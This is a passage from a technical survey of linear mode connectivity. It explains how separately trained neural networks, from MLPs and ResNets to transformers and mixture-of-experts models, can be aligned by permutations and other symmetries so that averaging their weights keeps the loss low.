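*Weight matching* needs no data. It looks for the order of B that brings its weights closest to A's, or equivalently the one with the largest dot product between the two weight vectors. In the two-neuron example, the dot product is −4 as the networks stand and 4 after the swap. In a deeper network the quantity to maximize is

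⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, P₃W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩ + …

where the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. Each P appears in two terms, because a neuron has weights coming in and weights going out, so one can't choose the layers' orders separately. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights. They settle for coordinate descent:

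1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. Finding the best order for this layer is now an ordinary assignment problem, so solve it.
3. Go through the hidden layers again and again in random order until nothing changes.

Every change increases the total and there are finitely many orders, so the procedure must stop, though not necessarily at the best order. It took 3 seconds for the network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. When Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's neurons, the procedure recovered the original order in three or four passes.

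The third method learns the order by gradient descent on the loss at the midpoint. It keeps a set of adjustable weights, starting from A's. At each step it finds the reordering of B closest to those weights, averages it with A and computes the loss. It then updates the adjustable weights as if they were the reordered weights, a trick called a *straight-through estimator*. This method gave the lowest barriers but was by far the slowest. Weight matching gave barriers surprisingly close to these, given that it uses no data.

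All three methods removed the barrier between the 512-neuron networks trained on handwritten digits. With weight matching or the learned order, networks interpolated between the two had lower loss on test images than either original network.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 kept a barrier at their normal widths. The barrier fell as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the layers, and for ResNet-20 it reached zero, which nobody had shown before for separately trained ResNets. According to *BUMP*, this took networks 16 to 32 times as wide as normal. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%, and the merged network classified 51% of images correctly. A single pass through the layers would have given about 7%.

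Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, found the same dependence on width in fully connected networks. Reordering removed the barrier in wide networks, but they found no order that did so in narrow ones. They took this as a sign that narrow solutions really are different, though a suitable order may exist that their search did not find. Their own work shows that a search can fail in this way. Ainsworth and colleagues could not align networks early in training, but Benzing and colleagues found that the order found at the end of training can connect even the untrained networks, so a suitable order existed from the start.

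The conjecture is therefore much easier to support than to refute. There are too many possible neuron orders to rule them all out, and one can always blame a remaining barrier on insufficient width. Extreme width may also make reordering unnecessary. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) describes very wide networks that perform well when averaged in their original order, once the outputs are rescaled.

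### A pair that no order can align

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks that solve the same task perfectly but have a barrier between them however their neurons are reordered. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and a point is positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons and outputs y = −g₁ − g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the values of the second layer's neurons. It labels a point positive when y ≥ 0.

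| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₂) | g₁ = ReLU(1 − h₁), g₂ = ReLU(h₂) |
| B | h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(1 + x₂) | g₁ = ReLU(h₁), g₂ = ReLU(1 − h₂) |

In A, the first layer tests the sign of x₂ and passes x₁ along as 1 − x₁, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it is never negative in this square. The second layer tests the sign of x₁. B tests x₁ first and x₂ second. Both networks compute y = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) at every point in the square.

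Each of B's two hidden layers can be ordered in two ways, so B has only four possible orders. With two of them, the network halfway between A and B labels every point negative. With the other two, it labels a point positive whenever x₁ ≤ x₂, which covers half the square instead of a quarter. It mislabels a quarter of the square in all four cases. Reordering can't fix this because it only moves neurons within a layer, so it can't move a test from one layer to another.

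A and B don't align even though they have the same architecture and compute the same function on the data, so those two facts can't guarantee alignment. Alignment also depends on which solutions the training procedure finds. Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights by hand, and the conjecture covers only solutions that SGD is likely to reach, so the example does not contradict it. But if SGD solutions do align, SGD must tend to produce networks that compute similar things in the same layer across runs. Ainsworth and colleagues leave open why it would.

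Their list of known failures also suggests that training matters. Networks that recognize handwritten digits align perfectly under the usual settings, but not if the learning rate is too low for SGD or too high for Adam, another common optimizer. Architecture matters as well, since the list also includes ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design leaves it unusually few permutation symmetries.

If the arbitrary order of neurons causes the barrier, fixing that order before training should remove the barrier without any alignment. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyzes networks built this way. Each layer uses the weights F + D ⊙ W, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts only W, while F and D are fixed and shared by every run. For example, freezing a different small set of incoming weights for each neuron ensures that no two neurons are interchangeable.

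Some networks of this kind have LMC without alignment, which supports the conjecture's explanation of the barrier. Others do not, which Bürgin and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of real data. A neuron that has no access to one pixel can often recover its value from correlated pixels nearby, so it can still take over another neuron's role. Their analysis suggests that the neurons' order becomes consistent between runs only when such a swap would require much larger weights.

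### Why aligned deep networks still fail

Even good alignment left deep networks with a large barrier. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced much of it to activations that vary too little. Consider a pair of matched neurons in the first layer, and let X_A and X_B be their values before the ReLU. If both have variance V over the data and their correlation is ρ, the neuron in the averaged network has variance

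Var(½(X_A + X_B)) = ½(1 + ρ)·V

Perfectly matched neurons would have ρ = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 0.7V, a loss of 30%. If every layer lost the same share, only about 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the measurements fit the predicted decline. In an averaged 35-layer network, the last activations hardly varied between inputs, so the network could no longer distinguish between them.

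The correction, called REPAIR, scales and shifts each neuron's activations in the averaged network so that their mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. For a first-layer neuron with ρ = 0.4, this means multiplying the standard deviation by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. Deeper layers require measuring the averaged network's own activations, and about 5,000 training examples are enough for this. Folding the scales and shifts into the weights then gives a network with the same architecture as the originals.

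Accuracy halfway between two aligned ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it rose from under 1% to 56.5%, still 20 percentage points below the originals. Doubling that network's width reduced the gap to 13 points.

REPAIR also explains why two earlier studies disagreed. In 2020 Singh and Jaggi found a 16-point barrier between aligned ResNet-18s, while *Git Re-Basin* reported no barrier between wide ResNet-20s. Singh and Jaggi's networks used batch normalization, which scales activations by statistics stored during training, and those statistics are wrong for an averaged network. *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalization instead, which recalculates the scale for every input and so partly corrects the loss of variance by itself. REPAIR tested both kinds of ResNet-20 at eight times the normal width. Its correction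 raised the midpoint's accuracy from 90.3% to 93.2% with layer normalization and from 32.3% to 94.4% with batch normalization.

As Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, a rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the two solutions. Their result therefore supports a looser claim than the conjecture, namely that averaging works at ordinary widths after reordering and rescaling. If two runs learned the same features in a different order, matched neurons would have correlations close to 1. The correlation of 0.4 indicates that, at these widths, the two networks have learned related but not identical features.

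Aligned averaging can still combine what two networks learned from different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one network mostly on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and another mostly on the remaining 50. After alignment, a network on the line between the two had a lower test loss over all the classes than either original, though not a higher accuracy. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with REPAIR and standard ResNets, and the best test loss fell from 1.73 to 1.30. In the original experiment, averaging the outputs of both networks worked better than merging them, as did training one network on all the data.

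### A proof for wide two-layer networks

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, proved that alignment works for trained networks with one very wide hidden layer. The network is an average over N neurons,

f(x; θ) = (1/N)·[a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

where σ is the nonlinearity. The main assumptions are:

- Both networks start from independent random weights drawn from the same distribution, and SGD trains them for the same length of time with small steps to reduce the squared error.
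- The data and the starting weights are bounded.
- σ is smooth enough and bounded, like the S-shaped sigmoid function. The theorem as stated excludes ReLU, though Ferbach and colleagues say that a weaker condition would do.

Choose any error ε and any probability of failure. If N is large enough, and the steps are small enough for that N, then with the required probability there is a reordering θ̃_B of the second network such that

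|f(x; (1 − t)θ_A + tθ̃_B) − (1 − t)·f(x; θ_A) − t·f(x; θ_B)| ≤ ε

for every t from 0 to 1 and almost every input x. Because the squared error is convex, the loss along the line can then exceed the weighted average of the losses at its ends only slightly.

The proof relies on earlier work showing that neurons in such wide networks develop almost independently during training. The neurons of the two trained networks are then like two large random samples from the same distribution. If the samples are large enough, each neuron in the first network can be paired with a nearby neuron in the second. *Optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, gives the typical distance between paired neurons.

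In this theorem, the barrier vanishes because the aligned networks have nearly the same weights. The loss can stay low along the straight line between them without having any special shape. The networks in *REPAIR*, with correlations around 0.4 between matched neurons, are far from this limit.

Pairing points gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows. For untrained networks with m₀ inputs, Ferbach and colleagues need a hidden layer of roughly (1/ε)^m₀ neurons, fewer than the (1/ε)^(2m₀+4) needed by Entezari and colleagues. In deeper networks, each layer's required width is about 1/ε raised to the power of the previous layer's required width. Ignoring constants, five inputs and ε = 0.1 would require 10⁵ neurons in the first hidden layer and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the second. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for pairing the neurons of a layer, so avoiding this growth would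 require different assumptions. Their result for deep networks also assumes that the neurons within a layer have independent weights, which is true before training but unproven afterward.

Real networks align at far smaller widths. Ferbach and colleagues suggest that training concentrates the neurons' weights near a space of fewer dimensions, where it is easier to find pairs of neurons with similar weights. Their experiments with three-layer networks on handwritten digits partly support this. Matching methods tended to leave smaller barriers when the matrices they compared had fewer effective dimensions. The pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate, and results with Adam were inconclusive.

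More width may not always help, either. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network. As width increased, the barrier that remained after alignment fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent.

### Small gains near the ends of the line

Most studies of aligned networks look at the midpoint, where the barrier is usually highest. In November 2026, *BUMP* reported that accuracy rises slightly near the ends of the line between two networks before it drops toward the middle. The experiment used 100 ResNet-20s at each of several widths, trained on CIFAR-10 and aligned in pairs by weight matching. At 16 times the normal width, moving a network 10% of the way toward its partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.181 percentage points, or about 18 more correct images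 out of 10,000. The average gain was 0.118 points at eight times the width and 0.053 at four times. The effect was negligible at normal and double width, where alignment leaves a large barrier.

These gains are small, and the individual results at the greatest width had a standard deviation of 0.137 points, so some networks gained nothing. The controls make the finding more interesting, because they show that the gain depends on the direction of the move. These are the average changes in accuracy at 16 times the normal width:

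| Moving 10% of the way toward | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The aligned partner | +0.181 |
| The partner in its original order | −0.073 |
| A random point as far away as the aligned partner | −0.002 |
| The aligned partner, with a random half of the weight differences reversed | −0.077 |

Each weight changes by the same amount in the reversed version, so it is exactly as far away as the aligned partner, but the gain disappears. Another control tested whether noise in the outputs could explain the gain. The improved network's *logits*, the scores it gives each class, are nearly a constant multiple of the original network's. Scaling all the scores can't change which is highest, and adding random noise of the measured size to the scaled scores did not raise accuracy either.

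The effect was often larger partway through training, and it also appeared in less accurate networks. When the researchers removed 95% of the weights, average accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, but the gain grew to about 1.5 points.

*BUMP* suggests that moving toward an aligned network sharpens the original network's own decisions, but does not explain how. At the greatest width, the move changed the predicted class for about 120 of the 10,000 test images, and in about 111 of these cases the new prediction was the class the original network had ranked second. Of the roughly 60 images that the move corrected, the partner's top prediction matched the new one on 40.7 on average, compared with 39.3 for an unrelated third network. These results do not support the explanation that the partner helps by supplying answers the original network lacks.

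## Transformers and large language models trained separately

Two training runs of the networks in the previous section can learn the same features but look different, mainly because their neurons are in different orders. Two transformers can also express the same features in different coordinates, which no reordering can match up.

### Changes that leave the function intact

Besides its feed-forward network, each transformer block has an *attention* layer, which moves information between tokens. Write the running vectors of all the tokens as the rows of a matrix X, known as the *residual stream*. An attention layer consists of several *heads*. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, each head adds this to the stream:

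softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d)·XW_V W_O

The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, give every pair of tokens a score. Here d is the width of the head. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights set how much each token contributes to the head's output, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it contributes.

The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads makes no difference. Within a head there is much more freedom. For any invertible matrix M,

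(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. The scores depend only on the product W_QW_Kᵀ, so they stay the same. In the same way, (W_V M)(M⁻¹W_O) = W_V W_O. A feed-forward layer doesn't have this freedom, because a nonlinearity sits between its two matrices and acts on each neuron separately.

Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, show how this can make averaging fail. Suppose two models have the same head, except that the second model's query matrix is multiplied by c and its key matrix is divided by c. Averaging the matrices multiplies the scores by (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4, which is 4/3 for c = 3 and grows without limit as c does. If M = −I, the averaged query and key matrices are zero, so every score is zero and the head gives all tokens equal weight, even though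 both original heads work.

The residual stream has a symmetry of its own, which Ashkboos and colleagues used in 2024 to compress language models. Each block reads the stream through a normalization step. The simplest kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned *gain*. Let G be a rotation or reflection, so that GᵀG = I. Since G doesn't change a vector's length, RMSNorm without gains satisfies

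RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G

Gains break this equation because they stretch particular coordinates. But a weight matrix W comes right after the gains γ, so one can first replace W with diag(γ)W and set all the gains to 1. One can then multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by G on the right, and every matrix that reads from it by Gᵀ on the left. Each block still receives RMSNorm(xG)GᵀW = RMSNorm(x)W. Every layer must use the same G because the stream passes through them all. One can also rescale the whole stream, since the normalization divides out the scale. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. That subtraction is linear, so the matrices that write to the stream can absorb it.

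Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that for LayerNorm models this tests a variant of linear mode connectivity, because the straight line joins rewritten networks. They also classify the symmetries of a single attention layer. Except for exceptional weights, two such layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and in the invertible maps inside each head.

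These symmetries depend on how a model represents token positions. Adding a position vector to each token preserves all of them, but most current language models use *rotary* encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by angles proportional to position. The score for tokens m and n then depends on W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance m − n. M cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance, which leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of coordinates. In a head of width 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in M from 4,096 to 64. Rotary encodings don't restrict the symmetries of the value–output map.

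The theorem covers only exact equivalence for all inputs, not the approximate symmetries on real data that Bürgin and colleagues describe.

### Small transformers

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these symmetries to align small transformers trained from different random initializations. To extend weight matching, they used an exact formula to find the rotation that brings one model's residual-stream weights closest to the other's. They paired attention heads by comparing the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, which is easy because these products do not depend on M. The feed-forward neurons then only needed reordering, as in ordinary networks.

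Their *learned matching* starts from that answer and improves it by gradient descent on the loss, like the learned orders in *Git Re-Basin*. Each step computes the loss at a random point between 40% and 60% of the way along the line and adjusts the rotation as well as the orders. The table gives the barriers on test data for six-layer vision transformers and a six-layer version of GPT-2 trained on books.

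| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the matching can rotate the residual stream or only permute its coordinates. Rotation removes the remaining barrier for the vision transformers and about three quarters of it for GPT-2. With rotation, weight matching, which uses no data, also does about as well as learned matching with permutations. The GPT-2 models are still not linearly mode connected in any strict sense, since a barrier of 0.41 means a perplexity about 50% higher.

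### Moving both ends

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to public models of up to 7 billion parameters. They added the invertible maps inside the heads to the search, and they let both models change coordinates. Their *dual learned matching* works as follows:

1. Align the models by weight matching, and keep the resulting orders of heads and neurons fixed.
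2. Give each model its own adjustable scale and rotation for the residual stream, and its own adjustable maps inside each head. All of these start by changing nothing.
3. Draw a random t between 0 and 1 and a batch of data, and compute the loss of the network a fraction t of the way along the line.
4. Adjust both models' maps to lower that loss, and repeat from step 3.

The maps must remain valid symmetries throughout optimization. Li and Shen mainly parametrize rotations as G = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹ with Sᵀ = −S, which ensures that GᵀG = I for any such S.

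Any line found by transforming both models has an equivalent line that transforms only one. Suppose G_A rotates the first model and G_B the second. Undoing G_A along the whole line returns the first model to its original coordinates without changing any network's function, so only the second model is still transformed. Li and Shen prove that the same holds for the other maps. Yet for Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, the barrier was 0.18 when both models could be transformed and 0.27 when only one could. The improvement must come from easier optimization, so the one-sided search missed better lines that it could have found.

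For language models, Li and Shen used separate portions of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to train the alignment and measure the barrier. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on a version without duplicates. The 1.8-billion-parameter models come from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and were trained on two different collections. OLMo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

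| Pair | Perplexity at the ends | Lowest on the line | Highest on the line | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 71.3, 64.7 | 45.4 | 82.5 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3, 24.5 | 16.7 | 33.8 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.7, 17.6 | 13.0 | 22.3 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2, 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 15.7, 15.0 | 11.7 | 26.7 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.8, 11.6 | 9.8 | 51.8 | 1.53 |

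Without alignment, these barriers range from 3.74 to 8.10, so alignment reduces them greatly. Li and Shen call the 160M result near-zero, although it means perplexity is about 20% higher. Size alone doesn't determine the barrier. Pythia's is the same at 6.9 billion parameters as at 160 million, while OLMo's is more than eight times as high. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization may explain the difference.

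For ViT-L, a large vision transformer, alignment lowered the barrier on ImageNet from 6.47 to 0.66. Accuracy stayed above 69% along the whole line between the aligned models, whereas averaging the unaligned models did no better than guessing. The two original models classify 83.0% and 85.8% of the images correctly, so the worst network on the line is still more than 13 points below the weaker original.

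Without the maps inside the heads, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.48 for the medium-sized ViT-B and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. In Pythia, the whole increase came from removing the value–output maps. Removing only the query–key maps had no effect, possibly because Pythia uses rotary encodings in part of each head, which leaves fewer query–key maps to choose from.

### Alignment without the loss

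Results at large scale are much less encouraging when the alignment uses only the weights. Weight matching lowered Li and Shen's barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04 for Pythia-160M, and raised it from 4.99 to 5.65 for Pythia-410M.

Tran and colleagues found something similar with their own data-free method, which pairs the heads and then finds the best invertible maps within each pair. They gave some layers of trained transformers new random weights and retrained only those layers, repeating this to produce several copies. When they retrained just the first attention layer, the copies were linearly connected after alignment. In a set of six-layer models, pairing the heads alone left 41% to 96% of the original barrier, and adding the invertible maps reduced this to 7% to 12%. When they retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers, they found linear mode connectivity only on small datasets,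 and not on ImageNet or three large text collections, even after extensive searches over head orders and random seeds.

They leave open whether a connection exists. As with neuron orders, the search may have missed a better alignment, and they know of no complete account of the symmetries of a whole deep network. Li and Shen's improvement from just moving both ends illustrates the problem.

### Mixture-of-experts models

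Many large language models replace the feed-forward network in a block with several smaller ones, called *experts*. For an input x, a *gate* gives expert i the score w_i·x + b_i, and a softmax turns the scores into weights for combining the experts' outputs. Sparse versions run only the few experts with the highest scores.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove that the gating has only two symmetries, under mild conditions for the dense version and stronger ones for the sparse version. One can reorder the experts together with their gates, or add the same vector to every w_i and the same number to every b_i. This addition shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't change the softmax output. The same holds at every point on the line between two networks, so the addition doesn't affect the barrier either. Only the order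 of the experts, and of the neurons within each expert, still has to be aligned.

One method pairs the experts by their gate weights, after subtracting the average over experts. Another pairs them by a summary of their internal weights that does not depend on the order of the neurons. Four experts have 24 possible orders, few enough to try them all. In vision transformers, the order that each method picked ranked between second and fifth on average, and its barrier was very close to the lowest of the 24. A poor order could be almost as bad as no alignment.

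Tran and colleagues found linear mode connectivity after aligning dense and sparse models trained on image and text datasets, including ImageNet and One Billion Word. They inserted new experts into a trained transformer and trained only the inserted parts. The models they connected therefore shared all their other weights, which makes them closer to copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint than to separately trained models. The experiments show that the order of the experts accounts for most of the barrier between such copies, but they do not test whether two mixture-of-experts models trained entirely separately would be linearly connected.

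### Discovering a line or creating one

Alignment changes a model's coordinates without changing its function, so in a literal sense every low-loss line it finds already existed. The usual interpretation is stronger: that the two models learned much the same thing in different coordinates. But a search with enough freedom might also find a low-loss line between models that learned different things.

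In Pythia-160M, the relative rotation of the residual stream has 294,528 adjustable numbers. Each of the 144 heads can add as many as 8,192 more, for a total of nearly 1.5 million. That is about 1% of the number of weights and far fewer than the curved paths from 2018 had, but it is still enough to fit a good deal of data.

Research on *stitching* gives a reason for caution about methods that train on the loss. Stitching feeds the activations from the first part of one network into the last part of another through a trained linear map (plus a constant), and many researchers have taken good accuracy as a sign that the two layers represent similar things. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) checked whether this measure rates each layer of a network as most similar to itself. When they trained the map to lower the classification loss, only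 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer passed this test. When they fitted the map to reproduce the receiving layer's usual activations, every layer in both networks passed. They argue that training on the loss produces unusual activations that the rest of the network happens to classify well. Stitching maps are less constrained than symmetries, which cannot change what the networks at the two ends compute. But symmetries can change what every network in between computes, and the loss-trained methods optimize these intermediate networks.

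In the experiments of Theus and colleagues, weight matching removed 79% of the barrier on CIFAR-10, even though it does not use the loss. Learned matching then left the orders of heads and neurons essentially unchanged and adjusted the rotation by angles mostly below 45 degrees, whereas unrelated rotations could differ by up to 180 degrees. One or two passes through the data were enough when learned matching started from weight matching, but without that start a barrier remained after 15 passes. These results suggest that, in these small models, training on the loss refines a correspondence that already exists in the weights. The runs that started without weight matching are weaker evidence for this, because gradient descent may have got stuck.

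Other observations suggest that training an alignment on the loss also shapes the line between the networks to suit the training objective. When Theus and colleagues trained only on the exact midpoint, the loss was low there but noticeably higher on either side. They also cite work by Ito, Yamada and Kumagai on alignments that reorder neurons. When weight matching aligns two networks to a third, the two tend to be connected to each other as well, but this is less true of alignments trained on the loss. One would expect the opposite if loss training had found coordinates common to all the networks.

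For the large language models, the evidence for discovery is weaker, since weight matching alone achieves almost nothing. The dips in perplexity near the ends of their lines are another reason for doubt. Moving Pythia-6.9B a tenth of the way toward its aligned partner lowers its perplexity on WikiText by about a quarter, while the same move without alignment raises it. *BUMP* found small gains near the ends of lines aligned without any loss training, so part of the dip may not come from such training. But ViT-L, aligned on images of the kind both models had already trained on, improves by less than 0.1 percentage points. The most likely explanation for the bulk of the dip is that the alignment adapts the networks on the line to WikiText, which the original models were never tuned for. If so, the barrier looks smaller than it should, because it compares adapted networks in the middle with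 unadapted ones at the ends. Perplexity on the Pythia-6.9B line rises by about 60% when measured from its lowest point, compared with 20% when measured from the ends.

Results on other tasks support this reading. The original Pythia-1B answers 83.9% of science questions correctly, while the aligned, interpolated model answers 64.4%. On questions about everyday physical reasoning, the scores are 71.0% and 56.4%, compared with 54.4% for interpolation without alignment and 50% for guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge the gap and suggest that training the alignment on more text might narrow it. But the maps could also learn more from the extra text, so a smaller gap would not by itself show that the models were equivalent before alignment.

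However, the method does not connect every pair of models. OLMo-7B still had a barrier of 1.53 after the same number of alignment steps as Pythia-6.9B. This suggests that the search cannot build a low-loss line between just any two language models of this size, although a lower learning rate may have contributed to OLMo's barrier.

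## What happens to activations when weights are averaged

A low loss barrier shows that an averaged network gives good answers, but not how it arrives at them. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined the hidden layers and found that when two image classifiers have no barrier between them, averaging their weights has nearly the same effect as averaging their activations. Later work found that averaging can also succeed in a second way, which requires the two networks to be as different as possible.

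### Averaging weights and averaging activations

Write h_ℓ(x; θ) for the activations of layer ℓ in a network with weights θ and input x. Two solutions have *layerwise linear feature connectivity* (LLFC) if, for every layer and every t from 0 to 1, some positive number c satisfies

c·h_ℓ(x; (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) = (1 − t)·h_ℓ(x; θ_A) + t·h_ℓ(x; θ_B)

The left side is the activation of the network with averaged weights, and the right side is the average of the two original networks' activations. The factor c allows the two sides to differ in length, so they only have to point in the same direction.

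Two examples from earlier sections show how this can hold or fail. In the first, network B doubles the weights into A's upper neuron and halves the weight out of it. For the input (1, 0), the hidden activations are (1, 0) in A, (2, 0) in B and (1.5, 0) in the network halfway between them, which is exactly the average. The halfway network outputs 1.125 where both originals output 1, so c is 0.89 at the output. In the second example, A and B have the same two neurons in opposite orders. For x = 1, their hidden activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (½, ½), but the network with averaged weights has activations (0, 0), which no value of c can scale to (½, ½).

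Zhou and colleagues tested real networks by computing the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation on test images, at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Some pairs were copies that shared their early training, for example the first 5 of 160 passes through the data for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Others were trained separately and then aligned using the method from *Git Re-Basin*, including ResNet-20s at 32 times the normal width. The similarity was close to 1 in almost every layer, and c was close to 1 in most cases.

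They compared these scores with two baselines. The first was the similarity between the activations of the two original networks, which was clearly below 1. This matters because if the originals already had the same activations, their average would match almost anything near them. The second was the same test on separately trained networks with no alignment, which have a high barrier. The two sides of the equation agreed much less for those pairs.

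The comparison with the original networks is less strict than it seems. Suppose the two networks' activations have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the averaged network simply copied one network's activations, their cosine similarity to the average of both networks' activations would still be √((1 + 0.6)/2), or about 0.89. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between the averaged network's activations and those of each original network.

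### What LLFC guarantees about errors

Suppose two classifiers satisfy LLFC at the output layer and each misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the inputs. If both classify an input correctly, the correct class has the highest score in both output vectors, and therefore in any weighted average of them. Dividing by c doesn't change which score is highest. So the averaged network can be wrong only where at least one of the originals is wrong, which is at most a fraction 2ε of the inputs.

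This guarantee is fairly loose. For two networks with 9% error, it allows up to 18%, but the error could reach 18% only if the two networks never failed on the same image. If c = 1 and the loss is a convex function of the outputs, as cross-entropy is, the loss barrier measured against the chord is zero.

Linear mode connectivity (LMC) does not in general imply LLFC, because low loss constrains only the outputs, and hidden layers could produce good outputs in many ways. The finding that LLFC regularly accompanies LMC is therefore empirical, and the 2023 experiments cover only image classifiers.

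### Two conditions that produce LLFC

Zhou and colleagues derive LLFC from two conditions. The first, *weak additivity*, is that ReLU behaves linearly on the values that the two networks feed into it. If a and b are the values that reach a given neuron in A and B, then

ReLU((1 − t)a + tb) = (1 − t)·ReLU(a) + t·ReLU(b)

The ReLU of the average of a and b equals the average of their ReLUs when a and b have the same sign, but not when their signs differ. For a = 3 and b = −1, the ReLU of the average is 1, while the average of the ReLUs is 1.5. Exact weak additivity therefore means that corresponding neurons are never on in one network and off in the other for the same input.

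The other condition, *commutativity*, concerns the weights W_A and W_B of a layer and the activations h_A and h_B that enter it:

W_A h_A + W_B h_B = W_A h_B + W_B h_A

Moving everything to one side turns this into (W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B) = 0.

To see why the two conditions suffice, suppose the averaged network's activations entering some layer are already (1 − t)h_A + th_B. This is true at the first layer, where all the networks receive the same x. Multiplying by the averaged weights gives

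[(1 − t)W_A + tW_B]·[(1 − t)h_A + th_B] = (1 − t)W_A h_A + tW_B h_B − t(1 − t)(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B)

Commutativity removes the last term, leaving the average of the values that reach the neurons in A and B, plus the averaged constant terms if the layer has any. By weak additivity, applying ReLU to this sum gives the average of A's and B's activations. The same argument applies to each later layer through the output, with c = 1 throughout.

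Neuron matching helps because it shrinks the product (W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B). Weight matching shrinks the first factor, and activation matching shrinks the second. Minimizing the product itself would be more direct, but Zhou and colleagues show that this involves quadratic assignment problems, which are NP-hard.

The product can also be small when neither factor is. Zhou and colleagues found that the weights and activations of linearly connected networks often differed substantially, yet the mismatch in the commutativity equation was negligible by comparison. The activations seem to differ mainly in directions that the weight difference maps to nearly zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is easier when weight matrices have *low rank*, meaning that relatively few input directions affect their output. That could explain why alignment is known to fail in narrow networks, which have few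 unused directions, and early in training, when the weights still resemble random matrices and nearly every direction affects their output.

The derivation also gives a way to recognize networks that lack LLFC. If matched neurons are equally correlated in every layer, averaging their activations removes the same share of the variance in every layer. In the ordinary-width networks of *REPAIR*, the share removed grew with depth, so those networks cannot have had LLFC with c close to 1.

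### Running half of one network and half of another

If two networks represent an input similarly enough, one should be able to feed the activations from the first part of A straight into the last part of B. This is stitching without the trained map, so it avoids the worry that the map itself learns to classify. Zhou and colleagues tried it at many layers of networks that had shared their early training:

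| Network | Error of A and B (%) | Error after stitching, best to worst layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 1.9, 1.8 | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9, 7.1 | 6.9 to 11.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.7, 8.6 | 9.0 to 13.4 |

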